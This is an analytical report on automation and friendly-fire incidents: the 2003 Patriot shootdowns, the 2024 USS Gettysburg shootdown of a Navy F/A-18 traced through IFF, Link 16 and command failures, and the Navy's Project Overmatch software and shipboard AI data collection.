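About 100 miles further south, the second F/A-18 appeared as a missile on Alpha Battery's screen. Riggs's sources said the officers there had orders to launch but had more time, and held fire while they examined the flight data. The next day, Echo's radar displayed fifteen missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the system and did not fire.

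His account needs some caution because it says the Tornado appeared as a cruise missile in one passage and as a ballistic missile in another, contrary to the official finding. However, it agrees with Hawley's account on the order to ready the launchers. The battalion's data recorders were not working, so nobody can check the seconds in between the way investigators could for the Vincennes.

The soldiers knew about the false tracks before the invasion. Riggs had by then seen them appear repeatedly in Kuwait, and had watched a contractor's employee burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal Army report that he quotes found that a battery in Jordan had the same problem before the war, but that nobody told some of the units in Kuwait about it.

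### Two wrong shots in eleven

Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage.

| Compared with | Incidents counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 11 Patriot engagements | 2 shootdowns | 18% |
| 12 incidents, including the F-16's attack | 3 | 25% |
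| 41,000 coalition flights | 2 shootdowns | 0.005% |

Hawley uses the first count and *Machine Failing* uses the second. The first better measures Patriot's mistakes, because Patriot did not fire in the F-16 incident.

The nine successes cover only ballistic missiles. According to *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information pointed out that Patriot had not coped with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles, and that the ballistic missiles were slower and easier targets than the Scuds of 1991. The Defense Science Board accepted that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but thought they were somewhat demanding targets because they had a short range and had to be intercepted high up in case they carried chemical agents.

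The first and last rows of the table describe the same two shootdowns. A coalition aircraft had about a one in 20,000 chance of being shot down by Patriot on any flight. Because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile, even that small error rate made nearly one shot in five wrong.

### Where each failure began

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Broad criteria matched a descending jet | False missile track, probably from radar interference |
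| IFF | Transponder failed without warning; battery lacked Mode 1 codes | A ghost track has no transponder to answer |
| Links | Voice relay only, no wider air picture | Batteries and command centre confirmed one another's error |
| Training | Generic threats, little practice with false alarms | Crews learned to trust the software; units did not share warnings about ghosts |
| Command | Self-defence rules allowed the shot; flight routes ignored Patriot positions | Order to ready launchers while batteries were in automatic mode |

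The Tornado was shot down only because several of these failures coincided. The board concluded that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, and narrower criteria might have prevented it too. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had generally performed "very poorly" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed a problem seen in many training exercises.

A better data link might have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew that shot it down knew too little about friendly traffic. The batteries involved in the F/A-18 shootdown had a working link, but it helped mislead their crews. Those crews needed information that another Patriot radar could not supply, such as the positions of returning Navy jets. The Defense Science Board wrote that people assumed Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft routinely shared and matched their tracks, but that the links, software and overall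 design to do so were "simply not there".

### Hawley on supervising a reliable machine

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The shootdowns had not surprised Hawley, who had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished paper twelve years earlier.

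He argues that automation replaces one job with a harder one. An operator who works through each engagement by hand practises constantly and knows what is around him, while a supervisor mostly watches. Because the system is usually right, the supervisor gets little practice at spotting errors and gradually stops looking for them. When an error occurs, he has to notice it, work out what is happening and step in, all in the minute when he is least prepared. He also needs to understand the software's rules well enough to see why it might be wrong, which takes more training than the old job did. But after 1991 the Army gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

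The figures from 2003 fit Vane's description. The coalition fielded about 60 batteries for 30 days, and they engaged nine missiles, or about one for every 200 days a battery was deployed. A soldier could serve through the whole campaign without seeing a correct missile alarm, and so have no chance to learn how one differed from a false alarm.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its mode setting. The Tornado shootdown supports his conclusion. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the incidents an operator confirmed the wrong target in semi-automatic mode, and the British board described a crew deciding whether to fire. That decision added little protection because the Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Laboratory experiments on automation bias are also consistent with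 Hawley's conclusion.

*Machine Failing* disagrees about the remedy. It argues that even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because bad IFF left them too little time and information to overrule the software. It traces the real failure to years earlier, when the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, settled the design and put off testing with users until it was too late to change much. Hawley also criticizes that process, so they disagree mainly about how much difference better crews could have made with the system they had.

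The evidence supports Hawley's argument in cases where crews had time to act. Alpha Battery's officers avoided a third shootdown by checking the data, and Echo's crew held fire the next day because it had learned to distrust the screen. The British board thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. When a crew had only seconds before a predicted impact, as Echo's did on 2 April, it is hard to see how extra training would have helped. Hawley's argument also rests on a few incidents and his own long experience, and he admits that specialists like him can predict the kinds of errors much better than their number or timing.

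### The cost of waiting

Stricter firing rules would have increased the risk of letting a real missile through. Commanders expected missiles with chemical warheads, and one of the first Patriot shots of the war protected a camp of 4,000 soldiers, according to Riggs. If letting a missile through would kill 50 people and firing at a friendly jet would kill one, then under the threshold formula used for Stark, a crew should fire whenever the chance of a real missile is above about 2 per cent, rather than wait until it is sure.

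This defence is much weaker for the Tornado. The Patriot crew believed an anti-radiation missile was heading for its own radar, and when one hit a Patriot radar the following day, nobody was hurt. If killing two airmen is four times as bad as losing a radar, the crew should be at least 80 per cent sure the target is a missile before firing. The right figure may well be lower, because an anti-radiation missile can also kill the Patriot crew, and a battery without its radar can't protect the troops behind it. Even so, there was a good case for requiring more certainty before firing in self-defence than before firing at ballistic missiles.

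After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this practically took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. There were no more mistaken shots, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction may have done no harm only because the crews were lucky.

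Hawley wants automatic mode available for large missile attacks, which would overwhelm people who insist on checking everything. He objects to using the same mode with the same trust when many friendly aircraft are flying.

### Patriot and Aegis compared

Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems to separate the effect of the machine from that of the organization using it. Both systems can identify tracks automatically, recommend targets and fire without a human command. But the Army made automatic engagement the default and trained its crews with what critics called "rote drills". The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each track, even when the software could do it, and its training material warned that IFF might be faulty.

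They conclude that the Army was biased towards the system and the Navy towards the human. The Navy's approach was not safe either, since it did not prevent the Vincennes disaster.

The comparison is useful, but two organizations and a handful of accidents are too few to establish how much the difference in training mattered. The equipment also gave people different amounts of control. An Aegis captain can mix four settings and choose the conditions for each, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points where an operator can influence an engagement. Crew size differed too, with two soldiers at a battery's screens and eleven people in the cruiser team described earlier.

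The Navy was also less sceptical than the label suggests. The 1991 manual that Kahn and colleagues quote also includes the instruction that if time is short and sailors cannot get the right IFF reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew following that advice would have had good reason to shoot at the Tornado. In 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down one of the Navy's own fighters.

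### What changed afterwards

The British board's reviewer recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning work for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. With either change, the crew could have learned that they needed to use the procedure for a failed transponder.

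The Defense Science Board wanted a repaired Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better sharing of the air picture, and software that gave operators more control. According to Hawley, the Army added checks to its engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews how to question a classification. He thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. But the Army did not lengthen training substantially, and soldiers still moved on before they had mastered the job. When he wrote in 2017, the Air Force still had to approve every Patriot shot.

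Testing such changes is difficult because a trial with one drone in an empty sky cannot reproduce the conditions that led to the shootdowns. In its fiscal 2005 assessment, DOT&E wrote that judging a Patriot battalion required simulators that could load the system with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. The Army did run user tests on later software, including one from May 2012 to January 2013. Hawley reported that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of upgrades, especially when crews met unscripted events they had not practised.

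## USS Gettysburg and the shootdown of a Navy fighter (2024)

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed about 30 metres from another. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both aircraft for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. They also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

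The jets had transponders and data links that should have identified them automatically. On the day of the shootdown, Fortune (2024) reported that it was unclear how Gettysburg could mistake an F/A-18 for an enemy when the ships in a group stay linked by radar and radio. The Navy released a redacted version of its investigation in December 2025. According to Air Force Times, the 152-page report describes systems that had been failing for weeks while the watch team believed they were working.

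### The night of 21 December

Truman had entered the Red Sea on 14 December, and Gettysburg arrived four days later. The cruiser was responsible for the air and missile defence of the whole strike group, meaning the carrier, its aircraft and its escort ships. But officers on Truman controlled the fighters that hunted incoming missiles and drones. Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, calls this split "a small but crucial disconnect" in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, a close reading of the Navy's report. The split put the people who knew where the friendly jets were on a different ship from those who could launch missiles at them.

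The table uses Shukla's chronology, except for the return of Link 16, which comes from Air Force Times. All times are GMT, three hours behind Yemen.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:49 | Defensive fighters take off from Truman |
| 17:11 | An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft takes off and starts a CEC network |
| 18:15 | Gettysburg reports that it has lost Link 16 |
| 18:17 | Strike aircraft take off to attack Houthi targets |
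| 18:21 | Hawkeye reports three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles (324 km) away |
| 20:03 | Strike aircraft have released their weapons and turn back; Hawkeye tracks eight more threats |
| Just after 21:00 | Link 16 comes back |
| 21:09 | Two ships each fire at an incoming missile |
| 21:51 | All the strike aircraft are back on Truman |
| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
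| 23:24 | Gettysburg announces that it is engaging and fires its first missile |
| About 40 seconds later | Gettysburg fires its second missile |

It was the group's first strike on the Houthis, who fired back earlier than Gettysburg's crew expected. The group then moved some of the strike jets to defence, which meant more friendly aircraft in the air on jobs outside the original plan. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern.

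By 23:23 the strike aircraft had been back for an hour and a half. The Hawkeye, two fighter patrols and the jets that refuelled them were still flying, but people on Gettysburg thought every friendly aircraft had landed.

Naval Air Force Atlantic told TWZ that the jet Gettysburg hit had been on a refuelling mission (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). It was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew saw the missile launch and assumed the target was a drone, until the missile turned towards them. The second jet was 5 nautical miles behind, at 5,000 feet. Its pilot lit the afterburners and manoeuvred, and the missile fired at it passed behind the aircraft about five seconds after its motor burned out.

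A Navy helicopter was approaching Gettysburg's deck, and nobody had warned its crew either. The glare of the first launch washed out their night-vision goggles, and the cruiser fired the second missile while the helicopter was still nearby.

The officer coordinating air defence, the tactical action officer and Hodges handled the decision on Gettysburg. They fired the first missile in self-defence less than two minutes after detecting the tracks. The jet's speed and height should have raised doubts that it was a missile. It was flying at 154 metres per second, about half the speed of missiles like the one that nearly hit Gravely, and its height of about 600 metres was far too high for a sea-skimming missile. The public accounts do not explain how the three officers interpreted those figures, or whether they looked at them.

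### Six ways to identify a returning jet

| Source | What it should have given the crew | State that night |
|---|---|---|
| The flight plan | Which aircraft were due back, and when | A couple of printed slides, without the plan for the defensive fighters |
| Link 16 | Each jet's own report of its position and identity | Out for about three hours, then back but still faulty |
| IFF | A coded reply that only a friendly aircraft can send | Five failures and resets in five hours |
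| The ship's radar | A continuous track of each jet | Reduced coverage while the helicopter was landing |
| The Hawkeye | A second view from above | Trouble with its radar |
| CEC | Radar measurements and IFF replies from other units | Disputed |

The jets used Mode 5, the current encrypted form of IFF. In the week before the shootdown, Gettysburg's watch log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day, about one every two hours. On the last evening the rate was about one an hour. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the crew describing old replies that stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies that failed to appear, and some tracks that moved in spirals.

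Aegis has an automatic safeguard against this kind of accident. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the system queries a target before every launch and will not fire if it gets a valid Mode 5 reply. But if the ship's own equipment loses the reply before it reaches the program that controls the missiles, the program will not block the launch.

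Eyer wrote in early 2025, before the Navy released its report, and relied on unnamed sources. They told him that Gettysburg's main Aegis program sometimes delayed Mode 5 replies, electronic-warfare reports and the position reports that jets send over Link 16. He also reported that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 when Gettysburg fired. But if the program was delaying position reports, a jet that was transmitting normally would have seemed not to be. In Shukla's chronology, the defensive fighters and the strike aircraft took off with working links, which makes a fault on the cruiser somewhat more likely.

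The helicopter's landing may have caused the crew to lose an identification they already had. A cruiser shuts down part of its radar when a helicopter lands, because the beams could harm it. According to Eyer, at least one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the shutdown. When the radar picked up the jet again, somebody identified it as a "Vampire", the code word for an incoming missile. The new track presumably started without the old one's history, so the earlier reply would have helped only if the operator remembered it and spoke up.

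Accounts differ on whether CEC was working. Eyer wrote that it was down, that the crew knew this and did not report it, and that a working CEC would have made the mistake impossible. But in the parts of the investigation that TWZ quotes, watch-standers complained of "IFF not correlating with CEC", which suggests that CEC was delivering tracks at least some of the time but the ship's computers were failing to match IFF replies to them. The Hawkeye had also started a CEC network that evening. However, the investigators listed what TWZ prints as "CDEC", probably a misprint for CEC, among the ship's deficient systems.

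The quoted findings fit a faulty CEC better than one that was switched off or down all night, but they do not rule out an outage at 23:24. Either way, Eyer's claim that CEC would have prevented the shot is too strong. CEC could have given Gettysburg a Mode 5 reply received by another ship, but the cruiser would still have had to attach that reply to the right track, and the watch-standers said it was failing to do that.

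### Why the faults did not make anyone doubt the screens

Gettysburg's IFF kept working between failures, so its faults were harder to notice than a radar going dark. A missing reply looks the same whether an enemy missile did not answer or a friendly jet's answer was lost. The crew could reset the system to restore replies and carry on, and after a week of this, a reset may have seemed like routine upkeep.

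The strike group's standing orders required every ship to have "fully operable IFF systems". Gettysburg's crew did not report the five failures that evening, so the staff on Truman had no reason to treat the cruiser's identifications with extra caution. The Navy had known of a wider problem since early in the deployment, when, according to Business Insider, it found "significant degradation" in the system that lets the cruiser exchange tracks and identities with other units. But the people who needed this information at 23:23 did not have it.

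The watch in the CIC had just changed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction and saw the returning jets as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have marked them as friendly. This helps explain why investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, even though several watch-standers told them that IFF failed often. Sailors can know that a system is unreliable in general and still trust it on a particular night, especially if nobody mentions the latest fault at the handover.

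The crew's beliefs about IFF affect how much a missing reply should count. Suppose one in five unknown tracks approaching the ship that night was hostile, and a missile never sends a reply. The one-in-five figure and those below are invented, and the calculation uses the same odds rule as the earlier decision-aid example.

| | IFF working properly | IFF down half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a friendly jet shows no reply | 2% | 51% |
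| Increase in the odds of a hostile track when there is no reply | 50 times | 2 times |
| Chance that a silent track is hostile | 93% | 33% |

An officer who thinks IFF is working is nearly certain that the track is a missile, while an officer who knows about the failures should think it is probably friendly, even though both see the same screen.

Even then, a 33 per cent chance may be enough to justify firing if there is no time to learn more. If a missile could kill 37 people, as the Exocets did on Stark, and a mistaken shot could kill two, the earlier formula puts the threshold for firing at about 5 per cent. Hodges had good reason to fear waiting. But the formula assumes that the captain can only fire or hold fire, and he could also ask Truman whether it had jets on approach. In the ten seconds that takes, a missile flying at 306 metres per second covers about 3 km. Whether he had time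 to ask depends on how far away the tracks were, and the public accounts do not give the distance. The investigators found that watch-standers across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to a passage quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

Gettysburg and the rest of the Truman strike group had little practice consulting each other. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Over the first three months of the deployment, it was present for 23 per cent of the days when Truman flew aircraft. The group had planned to sail together for ten days before deploying, but a shortage of refuelling ships cut this to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).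 One strike group official told investigators, "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration."

Gettysburg's crew also took no part in planning the strike. Members of the air wing could not recall anyone from the air-defence commander's team at the rehearsal, and the slides sent to the cruiser did not give the distances at which ships and fighters were to hand over targets to each other. With a better plan, or a few more weeks of watching Truman recover its aircraft, the crew might have expected the refuelling jets to return last. Faulty IFF would then have mattered much less, because the crew would have been looking for two friendly aircraft descending towards the carrier.

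### Almost five minutes without an order to stop

The strike group used what the Navy calls command by negation. A subordinate commander acts on his own judgement and announces what he is doing, and his superior speaks up only to stop him. Gettysburg therefore did not need Truman's permission to fire. This saves time and resembles having a human "on the loop" of an automatic weapon, except that the superior is supervising another crew. It also has the same weakness, since the shot goes ahead if the supervisor is too confused or busy to stop it.

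At 23:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly forces, where the group had been tracking a supposed cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer on Truman supervising for the admiral, could have ordered Gettysburg to hold fire. According to a finding quoted by Air Force Times, he did not do so for "almost five minutes" after the first report of the engagement.

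He could have done very little about the first missile, since Gettysburg announced the engagement and fired within the same minute. The second missile left about 40 seconds later. That is little time to hear a report, realise it is wrong and get through on a crowded circuit, but an order to cease fire takes only a second or two to say. The investigators thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. The remaining four minutes also mattered, because Gettysburg was targeting a third aircraft. The accounts do not explain why the ship never fired at it.

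TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information. In Eyer's account, at least one woman on Truman said on the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but she was not persistent or forceful enough to get through. The Navy has a code word, "bittersweet", for a suspected friendly-fire incident.

The captain of Sides kept quiet in 1988 because he assumed that the crew of Vincennes knew something he didn't. Officers on Truman may have assumed the same about the crew of Gettysburg, which was the group's air-defence ship and the one with Aegis experts aboard. They also had less reason to question Gettysburg because they didn't know that its IFF had failed five times that evening.

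Shukla argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems all work, and that known faults in IFF or data links call for tighter control. This seems right, but it works only if the faults are known. It would also slow the response, as a similar restriction did for Patriot crews after the shootdowns of 2003. A less drastic rule could require only ships whose IFF has failed in the last few hours to ask the carrier about any track that is too slow or too high for a sea-skimming missile.

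### The captain and the fleet's software

Investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent and could have been prevented by action at multiple levels." They also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had limited what he could do.

The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little training together, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. All three concern people, and the summary does not mention equipment. The Aviationist goes further and reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists malfunctions of the ship's IFF and the Hawkeye's radar.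 The word "mechanical" may exclude software and electronics. If it does not, the statement is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings.

Navy officials were more open about equipment when they briefed reporters. One told TWZ that the IFF fault "was not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board", and that the Navy had found risky software errors in Aegis during the Red Sea fighting. Another said that more than $55 million had been spent on correcting these Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown, which destroyed a jet priced at roughly $60 million.

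The fleet-wide fault helps Hodges's case, but how much is debatable. More than 30 American warships had fought in the region, and if many of them had the same fault without shooting down a friendly jet, something else about Gettysburg must have mattered. Its lack of practice with Truman is an obvious candidate. But the comparison is weak unless we know how often IFF failed on the other ships, how many friendly jets flew near them at night, and how many near misses went unreported.

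Hodges was responsible for knowing the condition of his ship. His crew knew about the five resets in five hours, and a captain who insists on hearing about such problems usually does. But he can't fairly be blamed for software defects that nobody told him about. Eyer claims that the Navy rushed the delivery of the ship's Aegis program and did not tell the crew about its serious faults. Officials later admitted that there was a fleet-wide problem, which makes this claim more believable but does not confirm that anyone kept the faults from the crew.

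The investigators' judgement of the decision seems fair if they were right that there was time to check, but it explains only the last two minutes of the accident. Other people cut the joint training to two days, certified the group for combat, planned the strike without the air-defence ship, and failed to order a ceasefire. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the responsibility when he signed the report, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk".

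The Navy has not made public how it divided the blame in practice. Hodges left command in January 2025. Air Force Times reported that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times reported that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not show whether the Navy fired him for cause. A senior official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* said that accountability could range from taking away a sailor's watch qualification to procedures under military law, and that he felt no obligation to publish the results.

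The near miss also took time to become public. Central Command's first statement mentioned only the jet that Gettysburg hit. A few weeks later, Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second most senior officer, told a conference that the cruiser had fired on "F/A-18s", in the plural (Breaking Defense, 2025). Accounts by the aircrew also appeared on social media. Investigators wrote that the aircrew were upset because they thought nobody was acting to prevent another such incident.

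By December 2025 the Navy had started 15 training initiatives, and the official who spoke to TWZ said the software repairs were still under way. No public test shows how often Mode 5 replies now reach the right track, so outsiders can't tell whether the $55 million has solved the problem.

### Whether better automation would have prevented the shot

Repaired software very likely would have prevented the shootdown. If a valid Mode 5 reply had reached the missile-control program, Aegis would not have fired, whatever Hodges believed. But no ship can count on perfect equipment, and it is harder to decide how automation should behave when part of it has failed.

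When IFF is unreliable, warning the crew would be safer than preventing Aegis from firing. On Gettysburg, where IFF failed eleven times a day, a block on firing would have disarmed the group's main air-defence ship for part of every day while the Houthis were shooting at it. When an officer selects an unknown track to engage, the display could instead show "IFF failed 20 minutes ago" beside it. The computer could send the same warning to the carrier without waiting for a sailor to report the fault. Crews would soon ignore an alarm for every failure, so the warning should appear mainly when someone is about to rely on a missing IFF reply.

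A check on Truman might have worked better, because the carrier had the correct identification. The lawyer saw friendly symbols where Gettysburg was reporting a missile. A program could have made that comparison as soon as the cruiser announced its target, then sounded an alarm on both ships. The two ships would have had to agree on which track they meant, and the alarm would have had to reach Gettysburg by a route that was still working. It might have come too late for the first jet, but there were 40 seconds to prevent the shot at the second.

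More automation can also remove the useful habit of reporting aloud. Eyer reports that an operator on Gettysburg recognised the jet from its radar emissions and sent his report by pressing a button. The report got stuck in the computer, a type of fault the Navy had known about since 2021. If he had called it out, Hodges might have heard it. Spoken reports can be wrong, as on Vincennes, where sailors repeated a wrong identification aloud until everyone believed it, but the speaker can at least tell whether anyone has reacted.

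If Aegis had been set to fire by itself, the outcome would have depended on its doctrine statement. Under the invented statement from earlier, which covers only low, fast tracks, Aegis would not have fired at either jet, because both were far too high and the first was also too slow. Under a broader rule covering any unknown track approaching without an IFF reply, it would have fired at both, perhaps sooner than the crew did. A captain in the Red Sea would have been tempted to use the broader rule, because the Houthis also sent slow drones that the narrow one would miss.

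Technical faults helped lead Gettysburg's crew to mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile one, but a fault can also prevent a friendly-fire loss. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone by mistake. According to Business Insider, the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

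## Project Overmatch and the US Navy's uncrewed vessels (2020–2026)

The software faults behind the Gettysburg shootdown existed across the fleet, and a year later the Navy was still repairing them. The Navy had started Project Overmatch in October 2020 to install communications and decision software on ships much faster than its usual four to six years. Overmatch also helps develop the software that steers small uncrewed boats, which American forces first used in combat in July 2026. The Navy has published no measurements of how much time Overmatch saves a crew or how often its tools are wrong, so the case for it depends mostly on officials' claims.

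### What Overmatch does

The Navy kept Overmatch secret at first and still discloses little about it. Demarest (2023) reported on an early trial with an aircraft carrier and its escorts in *Navy tests secret Project Overmatch tech with Carl Vinson strike group*. The Navy then extended the network to more ships, according to *More Navy ships get Overmatch networking following Carl Vinson tests* (Demarest, 2024). Chen (2026) wrote for the Navy in *Anticipating the Future Fight* that by January 2026 more than 80 ships were deploying with something Overmatch had supplied.

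Much of the work on Overmatch concerns radio. A warship can usually send a message by satellite, directly to a ship within line of sight, or through an aircraft. If an enemy jams one of these paths, routing software can switch to another without waiting for an operator. The Navy has not explained how Overmatch chooses a path or how well the switching works under jamming. The Marine Corps has been slightly more open about its related project, Dynamis. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026) describes a "self-healing network" that keeps data moving when a connection fails.

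Overmatch also puts data into common formats. BGR's *The US Navy's Project Overmatch Sounds Massive* explains that ships must label and structure their images and files in set ways before they can enter a shared database, and that AI models on board do some of this work. Without common formats, an analyst has to read data on one screen and type it into another system. GAO, Congress's auditor, describes this "swivel chair" method in *Defense Command and Control* (April 2025). Retyping is slow and introduces mistakes, but the person doing it has to look at each item and may notice when something is wrong.

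| | In use, by the Navy's account | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Ships | More than 80 deploying with Overmatch capabilities | Which systems each ship has |
| Radio | Systems for resilient communications | How routing works, and its record under jamming |
| Decision tools | "AI-supported warfighting" tools | What they recommend, and how often they are wrong |
| Updates | New versions sent out continuously | How the Navy tests each version first |

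Public descriptions leave it unclear whether Overmatch can carry radar measurements fast enough to guide an interceptor, as CEC does. They focus more on messages, orders and a commander's view of the overall situation. If that is its main use, Overmatch will save more time in planning an attack or moving ships than in the last minute of a missile's flight.

The Navy is also developing an Integrated Combat System, which would replace the separate systems on different classes of ship. *How the US Navy is creating the 'nirvana of one combat system'* (Eckstein, 2023) reported that the Navy was separating the software from the hardware and developing decision aids. A crew could then get new software without new computers, and a sailor who changed ships would find a familiar system. But a fault in the common software could affect every ship that uses it.

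### New software for ships already at sea

Overmatch sends out updates much as a phone company does. Commander Rebecca Adams, who leads the installation work, told Chen that the Navy would have to accept more risk than it usually does with new systems, including a "lack of robust training." She argued that ships in a war would have to update their systems while operating or put themselves in danger.

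She has a good case. Gettysburg's crew reset its IFF five times in one evening, and a repair within days would have helped far more than one years later. But the same route can deliver a new fault to dozens of ships within days, and a crew used to one version may misjudge the next. An update that changes what a setting does could surprise an officer, as automatic mode did in 2003 when a Patriot officer ordered launchers to "ready".

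Her team trained 590 sailors on five systems in 2025. Spread over 80 ships, that would be about seven sailors per ship, fewer than the eleven in one cruiser's air-defence team. This is only a rough indication, because other sailors may have trained earlier or online.

An update can also improve a program on average while making it worse at the job that matters most. Take an invented program that identifies 9,800 airliners and 200 friendly fighters:

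| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners identified correctly | 97% | 99% |
| Friendly fighters identified correctly | 95% | 60% |
| Airliners misidentified | 294 | 98 |
| Fighters misidentified | 10 | 80 |
| All errors | 304 | 178 |

The crew of a ship that works with an aircraft carrier would be much better off with the old version, even though the new one makes 40% fewer errors in total. A tester who looked only at the total would approve the new version.

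To find such a problem before the fleet does, testers have to try each version against many kinds of traffic, including rare ones, which they cannot do with a few live exercises a year. A GAO report on the operational testing of new ships found that the Navy had no cohesive plan for investing in digital test tools and risked lacking those it says it needs. The finding concerns shipbuilding programmes in general, not Overmatch, but rapid updates make such tools more necessary.

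In July 2026 the Navy approved a strategy that goes further in the same direction. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) announces a five-step "Bits2Effects Cycle" for learning and adapting during a war. The Navy also promises to pick the best AI prospects, evaluate them quickly and expand those that work. The strategy would also "push risk determinations to the lowest level".

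That could help where local people know best, as when Gettysburg's crew knew about the IFF resets and Truman's staff did not. But a captain deciding whether a new program is safe sees only how it has worked on his own ship. If the program wrongly identifies a friendly jet once in a thousand ship-days, a captain on a six-month deployment will probably never see this happen, while a fleet of 80 ships would see it about once every 12 or 13 days. Somebody therefore has to collect error reports from every ship, whoever makes the final decision.

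### Training models on a ship's own data

In March 2026 the company Applied Intuition announced that it had delivered the first Data Edge Collection Kit, or DECK, to the Navy. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development*, the kit uses sensors to record thousands of hours of what happens around a ship, turns the recordings into data suitable for training AI, and uses that data to update other systems on board. John Phelan, then Secretary of the Navy, said it made ships into "learning systems, not static platforms".

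Jason Brown, who runs the company's defence business, compared DECK to the data collection behind driverless cars, which he called "a solved problem". The comparison works fairly well for navigation, since a vessel meets other traffic every day and the outcome of each encounter is soon clear. It works less well for recognising attacks, because a car passes thousands of pedestrians a week while most warships finish a deployment without facing a missile.

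Someone also has to label each recorded object before the model can be trained on it. The obvious source is the label that the crew gave it at the time. The labels from Vincennes would have trained the model to classify a climbing airliner with a civilian code as an F-14, and those from Gettysburg would have trained it to classify two returning Navy jets as cruise missiles. Those mistakes were notorious enough for somebody to correct the record, but smaller ones, such as a fishing boat that a tired sailor marked as suspicious, would probably stay in the data. If the sailor had accepted a label that the program suggested, the next version would be trained on the program's own output.

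An enemy who knew that a model was being retrained on ships' observations could try to manipulate it by sending aircraft towards a ship every week on the same harmless-looking path. Once the model treated that path as routine, the enemy could attack along it. People can be fooled in this way too, as Stark's watch was by months of Iraqi flights without an attack, but a retrained model could also spread the error to ships that had never been near the area.

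Recordings from many ships could still be useful, for example to show how often IFF replies go missing, which the public record on Gettysburg does not show. They are safest when used to test software, with people checking the labels on rare and dangerous cases before anyone uses the recordings to retrain it.

### A network shared by five countries

In October 2024 the United States signed an agreement on Overmatch with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, its partners in the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance. NAVWAR, the Navy command for information warfare, announced that allied specialists could work inside the project team and listed reliable control of uncrewed systems among the project's aims. NAVWAR's *Project Overmatch and Five Eyes Coalition Partners Strengthen Ties* (2025) reports that the partners tried their network at two exercises in 2024 and 2025 and planned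 a final demonstration at Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC) 2026, a very large exercise around Hawaii. RIMPAC 2026 ran from 24 June to 31 July, according to the US Third Fleet.

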